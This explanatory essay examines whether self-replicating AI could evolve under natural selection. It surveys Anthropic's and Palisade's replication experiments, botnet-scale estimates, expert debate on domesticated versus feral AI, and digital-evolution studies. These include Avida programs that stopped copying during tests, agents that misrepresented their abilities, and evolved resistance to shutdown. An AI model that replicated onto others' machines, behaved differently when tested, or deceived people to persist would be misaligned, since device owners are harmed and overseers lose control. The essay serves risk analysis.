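Anthropic also estimated what a replicator would gain from spreading widely, using the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. A botnet of about that size could carry some 133,000 copies of a model, according to Centrum.cz, or one for every 15 devices.

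Together, those copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, which would fit into five standard servers. A successful replicator of this kind would have an enormous number of hosts but very little ability to think. Taking over more boxes would add copies without making any of them more capable, unless the replicator split a larger model across more boxes, which would probably make it even slower.

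That suggests limits on what such a system could achieve by reasoning, but the system might still persist. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the copies might take days to double in number. Even if doubling took a week, a single copy could become 133,000 in about four months, provided that the copies kept finding new devices and nobody deleted any copies. Anthropic also raised the possibility that such models would spread to the more powerful processors in data centres, but its experiments on cheap devices did not test this.

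### The gap between capable models and small ones

GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, and the television boxes had one to four gigabytes of memory each. The models that could complete the process were therefore far too large for the boxes. Smaller models could run on the boxes, alone or in groups, but could not complete the process reliably. In Anthropic's terms, the ceiling (the most capable model that the available hardware can run) is still below the floor (the least capable model that can replicate).

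Palisade and Anthropic set different tasks, which may explain why Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself despite being small by these standards. A Palisade agent succeeded if it got a copy running on one new machine, and the model ran on a data-centre GPU. Anthropic wanted the process to continue through a whole network and was interested in much weaker hardware. Together, the results suggest that a fairly small model can already copy itself between suitable servers with weaknesses it can find, but nobody had shown the same on television boxes or ovens.

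Anthropic expects the gap to close quickly. It projects that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one that fits on cheap devices will reach the required ability by the end of 2026, which was 11 weeks away when the study came out. Replicators that carry their own weights would follow soon afterwards.

The projection has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that a general trend in small models will carry over to a long task in which one mistake can make the whole attempt fail, but models often improve at individual steps well before they can complete them in sequence. Second, it estimates when small models would pass a test on systems left vulnerable. Real devices with better protection would require more ability, so small models would take longer to reach the level needed to copy themselves onto those devices.

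The second weakness is smaller than it looks, because some cheap boxes ship with almost no protection. Kimwolf exploited this to infect millions of devices without a language model. A test without authentication is therefore more realistic for such devices than for company servers. The floor could also drop if people wrote part of the replicator as ordinary software, leaving less for the model to work out.

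Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models for laboratories and governments, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying around the summer of 2027. He added that Anthropic probably knows things about current research that he does not. The experts in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* broadly agreed that small models could soon be able to replicate. They disagreed with Anthropic mostly about what would follow.

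### How experts responded

A month before the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that in a year or less AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he describes the post as an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

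Anthropic's motives are open to suspicion because it sells access to closed models, and the study was about the dangers of open-weight models, which compete with them. Anthropic also filed to go public soon after it published the study. Cybernews presents the warning as part of the debate over closed and open AI. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies really are worried about recklessness at other AI companies.

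Martin's criticism applies much better to the warning than to the experiments. Anthropic reported that its test was easy, that GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere and that the floor and ceiling had not crossed, so readers can discount the results accordingly. The warning that small models may be months away from replicating depends on the extrapolation, and outsiders have less to check it against. Four months earlier, academic researchers with no model to sell had also found that a worm could use a language model to spread through a varied network.

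Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a well-known study of the Mirai botnet, told Engadget that "self-replicating" was somewhat of a misnomer, partly because Anthropic had divided a model among several devices. A traditional worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to install a small coordinating program on most machines and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

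A group of 15 boxes that together run a model could still count as a working copy on other hardware. But the whole group would then be what reproduces, and it would have to take over another 15 boxes to make one new copy. If one box failed or its owner unplugged it, the whole copy might stop until the system found a replacement. In Bailey's version, a few machines do the reasoning for many others, which is close to what the Toronto group built.

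Bailey also doubted that the threat was as new as Anthropic suggested. Mirai already infected many kinds of device, including routers and cameras with different processors, though people had to adapt it to each new type. An AI system that did this work itself would be new, but Bailey didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated that "in a compelling way". The test on nine types of hardware is some evidence of it, but the small model in that test was adapting to machines it already controlled. For an attacker, the harder part is often getting control of an unfamiliar machine.

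Others were more worried. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it was reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, given what had emerged about rogue AI activity in the previous three months. But she warned against treating the scenario as a prediction, telling Geo News that its likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

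### Outside the laboratory

Anthropic wrote in its October study that it had not yet seen a fully rogue replicator (reproduced in Dutch in Dutchcowboys' *AI-modellen kunnen zichzelf binnenkort kopiëren zonder dat we het kunnen stoppen*). Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*, points out that the company had not built one either. In May, O'Reilly similarly said that he knew of no local language model copying itself in the wild. Both statements are limited to what Anthropic and O'Reilly knew at the time, and the situation could change quickly.

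It is hard to know how much to infer from the lack of a known case, but the evidence is stronger against a replicator on millions of devices than against one on a few hundred. A small population of slow copies on television boxes could go unnoticed for some time. A very large one probably could not, since security researchers found and documented Kimwolf.

The first case may also start with a person. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that criminals can use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools instead of buying malicious models from one another. It also gives a reason why this had not yet produced anything like the laboratory worms. Much of the AI-written malware that researchers had found in use by June was poor, and one researcher thought attackers were not yet skilled enough to use AI on the scale they wanted.

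## Whether copies would vary, inherit and be selected by the environment

A program can spread to millions of machines without evolving. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves but have no source of mutations, and therefore class them as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. A defender who has learned to remove one copy can remove the rest in the same way. The argument's second and third premises are that self-replicating AI would differ from these viruses in that its copies would vary and pass on their differences, and the environment, rather than people, would determine which copies lasted.

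### Where differences between copies could come from

In living things, many new variants begin as copying errors. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair correct nearly all of these, leaving at most about one error per ten billion letters. For a genome of three billion letters, about the size of the human genome, that still allows about one new mutation in every three copies. Computers can copy more accurately, because a program that moves a file can calculate a short check number at both ends and send the file again if the numbers differ. A model's weights therefore normally arrive unchanged, and copying errors would produce almost no variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear what the main source of mutations would be.

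The most likely source of variation is the parts of an agent that change in use. An agent's instructions are ordinary text, and some agents can edit their own. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. The notes an agent keeps would also depend on the problems it met on its machine, so two identical copies could begin to diverge soon after starting work. In Anthropic's tests, notes of this kind made later copies better at setting up inference.

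Further training changes the weights themselves. One way to do this with less computing is to train an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that adjusts a large model's behaviour. But training still takes more memory and computing than running a model. A replicator might be able to retrain itself on data-centre chips, but it could hardly do so if confined to devices as slow as the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment.

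An agent may also switch to another company's model, or to a compressed version that fits a smaller machine. Its behaviour may then change a great deal while its text files stay the same. People add variation too. A replicator built on Qwen and one built on Llama would differ from the start, and according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), every new model adds to the supply of variation. If the set of models were fixed, though, the best spreader would soon displace the others, and nothing more would change until somebody released another model or the copies themselves changed.

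Language models usually generate text partly at random, so identical copies with the same task may act differently. One copy might happen to act in a way that escapes notice, but its descendants would benefit only if it had written down what it did.

### How much of this a copy would inherit

| What differs | Does the next copy get it? | How faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter, after further training | Yes, if the system copies the new files | Exactly |
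| Instructions | Yes | Exactly if the agent copies the file, loosely if it rewrites it |
| Notes and memory | Yes, if the agent hands them on | Loosely, since agents may summarise, add and drop material |
| A replacement model or tool | Only if the files include it or say where to find it | Exactly, as long as the replacement stays available |
| Luck in choosing words | No | Not at all |

How a system copies itself affects what its copies inherit. If a weight-based replicator downloaded its weights from a public site for each copy, the copies would not inherit any changes from further training, and only its notes and instructions could evolve.

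Imperfect inheritance weakens selection but does not necessarily stop it. In the earlier worked example, every new copy of a resistant system was also resistant. If only 90% of those copies are resistant, the resistant type grows by 52% per generation instead of 60% and ends up as about 91% of the population. If only half inherit the trait, growth falls to 20% and the resistant share levels off at about 44%, because resistant systems keep producing ordinary copies. If fewer than a quarter inherit it, the resistant type does not grow.

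The second premise is therefore plausible for agents that pass on their instructions and notes, but much weaker for a fixed program that installs the same public model every time. It is also unclear how long useful differences would keep building up. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most loops in which AI systems improve themselves level off quickly. The replication tests by Anthropic, Palisade and the Fudan group measured whether systems could copy themselves, not whether variants would compete and change over many generations.

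### Learning and borrowing compared with random mutation

An AI agent's copies can inherit what the agent has learned, unlike a weightlifter's children, who do not inherit the muscles their parent built. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals passed on traits they had acquired during life. It is one reason Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says AI could also evolve faster because it could improve itself by design instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

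Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out how much difference this could make. In their model, each member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in any generation. Members that choose wrongly leave no offspring, and the others leave m each. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, the lineage's average growth rate (in logarithms) is

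log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would grow fastest for a while and then die out the first time the other action succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the environment changes so that p is 0.9, while most of the population still has an f of 0.5. The loss is then about 0.37 per generation. If one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour and none of the population learns, selection takes about 25 generations on average to make that individual's descendants half of the population. If only one in a million has it, selection takes about 38. But if every lineage can learn, and each generation closes half of the remaining gap and passes the improvement on, f reaches 0.8 after two generations and the loss falls to a tenth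 of what it was, without a rare type having to spread.

Lo and Zhao also consider agents that generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. These agents adapt fastest if learning works well enough. In the most favourable case, the gain from n variants grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from one to 10.

These results are theoretical, and one of them limits the others. If an agent judges its variants by the wrong standard, searching more widely only leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection acts on actual outcomes, so it may correct the mistake, but slowly. An agent that keeps rewriting its instructions to finish its tasks faster does not necessarily get better at surviving on other people's machines, and it may get worse. Fast learning supports the selection argument only where what the agents learn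 also helps them to persist or make copies.

Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems intelligent enough to plan their successors would direct their own evolution, so the process would not be blind at all. That may be right for a single system in full control of its descendants. But if many such systems competed for the same machines, the environment would still determine whose plans left the most copies, however carefully they planned.

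An AI system could also borrow traits by finding useful code on the internet and adding it to its own, much as bacteria can pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of sharing makes AI evolution less Darwinian, because lines of descent become tangled and selection "loses traction". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it speeds evolution up. Both views can be right, because a useful trait that any lineage can adopt will spread, even though no lineage keeps its lead for long. bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, similarly argues that AI evolution acts on the particular traits that make a model more likely to be copied, rather than on the whole model. Borrowing therefore makes it more likely that toughness would become common, but less likely that one tough lineage would take over.

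### Breeders and ecosystems

In *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry counted AI as evolvable if its "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can evolve, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. Evolution therefore need not act on a whole model. Whether a setting is a breeder or an ecosystem depends on who or what does the selecting.

Breeder settings are common. Researchers have used evolutionary methods to improve programs since the 1960s. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists newer examples from the article, including Promptbreeder and AutoML-Zero. Promptbreeder evolves better prompts for language models. In AutoML-Zero, short programs built from basic mathematical operations evolved to rediscover core ideas of machine learning. In each case, people chose the test that variants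 had to pass.

The standard example of an ecosystem setting is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody gave them a goal. Programs that copied themselves successfully became common. Tierra shows that selection can happen in software without anyone choosing which programs survive, though it ran in a sealed environment and its programs were far simpler than a language model.

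An ecosystem setting can still include people. Defenders who delete copies of a rogue system are not breeding it, because they don't choose which copies survive. A farmer who culls aggressive dogs is breeding, since he means to keep the gentle ones. The defenders are more like a pest controller who wants to kill every rat but is left with the ones the poison missed.

According to The Brighter Side of News, the three researchers did not claim that AI had reached this point. People still maintained the systems, the systems could evolve only as far as developers allowed, and no known agent could fully replicate itself. Müller and colleagues had revised the last point by July, citing Palisade's experiment in their reply to Boudry.

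They expect a drift from breeding towards an ecosystem for several reasons. One is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape human control. Farmers bred cattle for milk and wheat for grain, and neither trait helps a cow or a plant escape. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not by itself bring an inclination to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to run commands and rent servers. Selecting an agent for skill at such work gives it more of the abilities that self-replication needs, even if it never becomes inclined to use them.

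The other reasons concern how a single breeder could lose control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so no developer controls what becomes of it. Selection also continues after release. A company might select for docility, but a platform might then promote whichever versions hold people's attention, while criminals keep the ones that get past filters. Some new methods also leave more of the breeding to the AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for evolving coding agents, picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests it, and can then use that version as the parent of others.

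### Tame animals and feral ones

Boudry and Friederich developed the opposing view in a 2025 reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process in which some variants leave more copies, including dog breeding, and AI certainly undergoes natural selection in that sense. His prediction that the resulting AI will be selfish depends on a narrower sense, in which nobody guides the process.

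Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet people have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and as feral if it escapes that control. Domestication is a matter of degree. Biologists often regard house cats as only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since developers decide which models to train, approve and release.

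Boudry and Friederich point out that a "domesticated" AI system is not necessarily safe, because its safety depends on what the breeder wants. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich also accept Hendrycks's conditional claim that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed over many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off.

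A feral AI population would at least start from tame ancestors. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, and suggested that AI selected for docility might similarly keep much of its training. That would help more if an ordinary assistant escaped by accident than if someone deliberately built a replicator from a model that had never had such training or had lost it. If docile copies were easier to remove, selection would gradually reduce docility.

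### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry answered the *PNAS* article in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), and later condensed his case into a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral". His main example of how firmly people still control AI evolution was the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite themselves but don't reproduce in the wild. As Boudry reads the original study, an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and human designers chose both sets. If that reading is right, the system shows that AI can supply its own variation, but it provides little evidence about whether selection is shifting towards the environment.

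In their reply of 2 July, Müller and colleagues argued that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, developers have to judge them by what they do in tests, because nobody can tell from the weights what else they might do, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports this argument, since a system that gets through 10,000 test runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about three in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million runs a day.

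Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour and knew nothing about genes. That is true, and it shows that judging by outward traits does not turn breeding into blind selection. The comparison is less reassuring about failures. A litter of badly behaved puppies harms a few people, and the breeder doesn't repeat the cross. If the rare failure were an agent that copied itself onto machines outside its developer's control, one failure could be enough to start a population.

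The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive behaviour gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry thinks such behaviour only looks like deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring because the trick works, whereas fooling people has no effect on a deployed language model's future copies. This is a good reason not to treat a lying chatbot as evidence of Darwinian evolution, but it holds only while developers decide which models to copy. A replicator that stayed on a machine by misleading the owner would leave more copies because the deception worked.

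Both sides think that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to show that AI will become dangerous, that breeding and unsupervised selection lead to different results, and that self-replicating AI systems in the wild would be a serious hazard. They disagree about whether humans are already losing control of AI reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that open weights, selection by many different users and the pursuit of ever more capable systems are weakening that control. Boudry thinks that a population with thousands of breeders remains a bred population until systems reproduce without anyone's decision.

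### Is the market a breeder?

Suppose people share agents as small bundles of text files, and each user copies whichever agent earns the most money or is most enjoyable to talk to. Nobody directs the overall process, even though a person decides on every copy. The *PNAS* article, in a passage Boudry quotes, describes this kind of arrangement as "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless decisions by people who had no common plan and often no intention of changing the breed. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type, just as dogs did not converge on one breed. This argument is weaker for people who run agents to make money, because they all want the same thing, whereas shepherds, hunters and lapdog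 owners wanted different things.

Which agents buyers favor also depends on what the buyers can see. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents, and an airline that neglects safety can lose customers. But air passengers hear about crashes and have good reason to care about them, while someone who runs a sales agent may see only its income. If one agent earns more by misleading customers, and its copies therefore grow by 10% a week relative to honest agents, it will go from 1% of the market to half in about 48 weeks, even if no user ever wanted a dishonest agent. Regulators or cheated customers could interrupt this, but only if they noticed the deception.

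So the market behaves like a breeder for traits that buyers notice and care about. Other traits can spread along with these without anyone choosing them, just as traditional breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Boudry would still blame human intentions, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. He has a point about responsibility, but that does not mean anyone selected for the outcome.

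The third premise also requires that human choices not decide which copies persist. bturtel argues that AI's dependence on human developers and hardware does not rule out natural selection, since parasites also rely on bodies that other genes built. But unlike a parasite's host, an agent's user chooses to reproduce it, and an unwanted agent disappears when its user deletes it. An agent sold on the market may be dishonest, addictive or badly made, but for the argument about self-replication it still counts as bred, because people choose whether to copy it.

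That would change if agents began to spend their earnings on new copies without asking anyone. Customers would still decide what to buy, but their money would keep the agent running without giving anyone a say in whether it reproduced. Such an agent would be roughly like a house cat that people feed but that finds its own mates. A personality self-replicator that paid its own bills would fit this description.

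Regulators would need a way to measure where an agent stands between these cases. Rana and Singh want them to assess selection pressures that include engagement and market performance as well as survival and evasion, so that list alone would not distinguish a popular chatbot from a feral one. The share of new copies that a person approved would be a more direct measure. It would be near 100% for today's commercial systems and near zero for a weight-based replicator on hijacked machines. For agents in between, it could mislead if owners routinely approved their agents' requests without reading them.

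## Whether selection would favour opportunism and resistance to shutdown

Suppose that self-replicating AI systems are already spreading on machines whose owners never invited them, and that nobody chooses which copies persist. According to the argument's fourth premise, the copies that persist will take whatever resources they can and be hard to stop. This runs together three claims:

- selection favours traits that lead to more surviving copies
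- those traits include taking resources from others
- those traits include avoiding shutdown

In his lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking together as traits that help information spread, but each needs its own evidence. The claim about surviving copies is close to true by definition, but we can't infer from it which traits help copies survive. In Tierra, the digital world in which Tom Ray let small programs compete, the first program had 80 instructions. Its smallest descendant had 22 and reproduced almost six times faster, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. Shorter programs are quicker to copy, an advantage that involves neither opportunism nor resistance to shutdown.

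Behaviour can be selfish in the biological sense without any selfish motive, as when lions kill other males' cubs. Boudry thinks the word "selfish" is misleading when people do the selecting. Saying that poodle genes "manipulate" the human liking for cute dogs adds nothing, because the breeders' taste already explains the poodle. That objection does not apply to AI copies that no person selected.

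### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known evidence that selection can favour taking from others comes from Tierra, Ray's system of self-copying programs. Ray started it with one program that could only copy itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the copying was deliberately faulty, so mutations were certain to occur. Tierra's software killed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, which freed memory for new ones. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but parasites and much else appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

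In Tierra, a single mutation could produce a parasite. Each program used short patterns in its code to mark certain places, including its end and the start of its copying routine. In Ray's example, a one-bit change turned the marker for the copying routine into an end marker. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and passed only those 45 to its offspring, which had no copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce if a neighbour had the routine, because programs could run each other's code. Ray (1996) reports in *parasites* that such programs copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts, since they had only about half as much to copy.

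Other programs evolved immunity, and some parasites then got around it. "Hyper-parasites" captured the processor time of parasites and used it to copy themselves. Groups of related programs began to run parts of one another's code to their mutual advantage, and cheats evolved that took processor time from these groups. Ray had predicted that freely evolving creatures would find ways of exploiting each other "that we would never think of".

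The hyper-parasites fit the claim about opportunism better than the parasites do. A parasite used its neighbour's code without removing it, and Ray told the Messenger that some parasites did their hosts no harm. Parasites also lacked a copying routine and needed a host's to reproduce, so their advantage shrank as they became more common.

Tierra offers much less evidence about shutdown. Only other programs acted to remove parasites, and the software eventually killed every program as it aged.

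### Programs that stopped copying when tested

Avida, another world of self-copying programs, is a closer comparison to shutdown. Its programs could run faster, and so copy themselves sooner, by performing certain calculations. Lehman and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to block such improvements so he could study how programs come to tolerate harmful mutations. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

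Copying rates stayed flat for a while, as Ofria intended, but then started to rise. He had been feeding the programs the same inputs in every test, and the population had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. The programs seemed not to reproduce at all in the test, but they reproduced faster than their ancestors outside it.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs had the same random mix as the normal environment. This helped, but some programs began to perform the useful calculations only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and the ones that got through copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

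None of these programs knew about the test or wanted to survive it. Ofria was trying to delete fast copiers, but his system could only delete programs that copied fast while he was measuring them. People who inspect AI systems and delete the ones that look dangerous would likewise miss any that looked safe only during inspection. Ofria eventually succeeded, but he could see and control everything in his programs' world, and nobody has that kind of access to other people's machines.

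This story also doesn't show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers specifically for surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The collection proves that programs can evolve to evade removal, but it doesn't show how many similar experiments ended with the programs failing.

### How much simple programs reveal about language models

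Tierra's designer made its programs easy to evolve. Lehman and colleagues point out that its instruction set tolerated faults, so a mutated program had a fair chance of still working. A random change to most software either does nothing or breaks something. An agent's written instructions are more like Tierra's code, because a language model can usually follow a reworded prompt.

Speed is a bigger difference. If each generation takes five days, as in the earlier example, a year has only 73 generations. Boudry supports a ban partly because of what self-replicating machinery can do given "a few million generations", but at that rate one million would take about 13,700 years. The slow pace matters less if a tough variant already exists and only has to spread, which took about 20 generations in the example, or if the systems improve themselves on purpose.

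Selection may also fail to produce a helpful trait. In another Avida experiment, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues tested whether programs would evolve the most complex calculation in that environment, which checks whether two numbers are equal. Only about half of the populations evolved it. Some of those did so through mutations that at first made the programs worse, in two cases by half.

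Populations can lose the ability to adapt. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that copied themselves exactly did better in the short run, though they could no longer improve. Similarly, an AI system that changed its own instructions might lose out to one that kept a working set unchanged. That would slow the selection of new forms of resistance to shutdown, but it would not remove any resistance the unchanged system already had.

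### A market of language-model agents

Direct evidence about language models is scarce. The closest experiment, reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), used populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic for pay. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each population lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

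The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before each problem. Every prompt descended from the same two sentences, which told the model that it was an assistant for an arithmetic service and should submit a numeric answer. The researchers created variation by having the model rewrite an existing prompt, without telling it what would count as an improvement.

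Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite its prompt and gave the new version to a replacement agent. They compared three conditions:

- In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units and computing was free.
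- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit.
- In the neutral condition there was no money. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random.

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market they were in. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

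| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The accuracy market produced prompts that told the model to work step by step and check its calculations. The token market produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Language models usually do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, but this uses tokens, which cost money. Agents that saved tokens therefore made more mistakes, and accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Among all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

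The neutral condition makes the result persuasive. Without selection, accuracy and token use both drifted upwards, apparently because the model tends to elaborate prompts when it rewrites them. This drift, which was not statistically significant with ten runs, belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the difference between parents and offspring. The token market pushed the population the opposite way, so a bias in the rewriting can't explain that result. In the accuracy market, selection explains the gain in accuracy, but token use did not rise clearly more than in the neutral condition.

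Selection was strong because agents that gave shorter answers stayed solvent for much longer. At 309 tokens per answer, an average agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. At 160 tokens, it still lost 60 units a round but lasted until its seventeenth. The population therefore evolved to go bankrupt more slowly, but it did not become profitable on average. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

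Pilgrim and colleagues think these agents resemble the selfish systems that Hendrycks describes, since they keep costs down while giving useless answers. The comparison is fair in that the agents collected full pay for bad work. But they never interacted, so they took nothing from each other, and they used less computing power over time. Low token use did make an agent less likely to be removed, which counts as resistance to shutdown in a very broad sense, but the agents did not evade anyone. The researchers meant to remove unprofitable agents, and using fewer tokens reduced an agent's losses.

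The agents also did not copy themselves. The researchers set the payment rules and the rule for choosing parents, so this is a breeder setting with a badly chosen standard. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The study does show that selection can work on ordinary prompts within 25 rounds. Every one of the many rewritten prompts still produced an agent that submitted answers, so instructions in plain language are evidently easy to evolve.

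Their review of earlier work includes an experiment that comes closer to opportunism. Agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. But each agent was learning from its own experience, so the dishonesty did not come from some agents leaving more copies than others.

### Danger without selfishness

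Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao published *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026. Pilgrim and colleagues cite it among works that warn of uncontrolled AI evolution, so one can evidently reject selfishness as the explanation without dismissing the risk.

The token market shows that an AI can be dangerous without being selfish. Its agents would be dangerous if someone relied on them to calculate drug doses, but their errors would not have to benefit them at anyone's expense. A replicator might similarly damage the machines it ran on by overheating them, even if this did not help it spread. Critics who show that selection would not make AI selfish have therefore not shown that it would make AI safe. The fourth premise, however, predicts specifically that copies will take resources and resist shutdown, so it needs evidence about those traits,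 not just evidence of harmful side effects.

### Cooperation, harmlessness and lying low

Natural selection also produces cooperation, as it did in Tierra. Lehman and colleagues describe small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and could signal with a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up when they found food. In experiments that favoured competition, some still lit up but parked behind the food, where the others couldn't see them.

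The effect of selection on language models may depend on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues summarise an experiment in which agents played a game of giving resources to one another for ten generations. In each generation, the better-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so the changes may partly reflect how each model passes on advice.

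Boudry and Friederich note that cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. One of them is close relatedness. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings, r is one half. For exact copies of an AI system it would be close to one, so selection could favour almost any help that did more good than it cost. But the copies would be helping each other, as the infected machines in the Toronto worm did by sharing computing power, and not the people whose machines they occupied.

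The argument that selection would make AI harmless to its hosts rests on an analogy with parasites. Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal. A biologically informed reader told him that a dead host can't infect anyone, and that an AI closely tied to humans would face similar pressure to do little harm. Boudry agreed that a virus's success under selection depends only on how well it spreads, which means that harm to the host matters only through its effect on spreading.

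In a second invented example, three variants differ in how much of a machine's computing power they take. A copy that takes more can reproduce sooner, but the owner is more likely to notice and delete it.

| Use of the machine | Makes a copy every | Stays for | Copies made in that time | Population doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 days | 200 days | 4 | 46 days |
| Moderate | 10 days | 60 days | 6 | 8 days |
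| Heavy | 4 days | 8 days | 2 | 5.5 days |

While vulnerable machines are plentiful, the heavy user spreads fastest, even though each of its copies soon disappears. Once most of the machines are occupied, new copies have trouble finding a free one, and how many copies each one can make in total matters more than how quickly it makes them. Each copy of the moderate user can make six more under good conditions, so this variant can maintain its numbers as long as one in six vulnerable machines is free. The light user needs one in four and the heavy user one in two, so both would eventually die out in competition with the moderate user.

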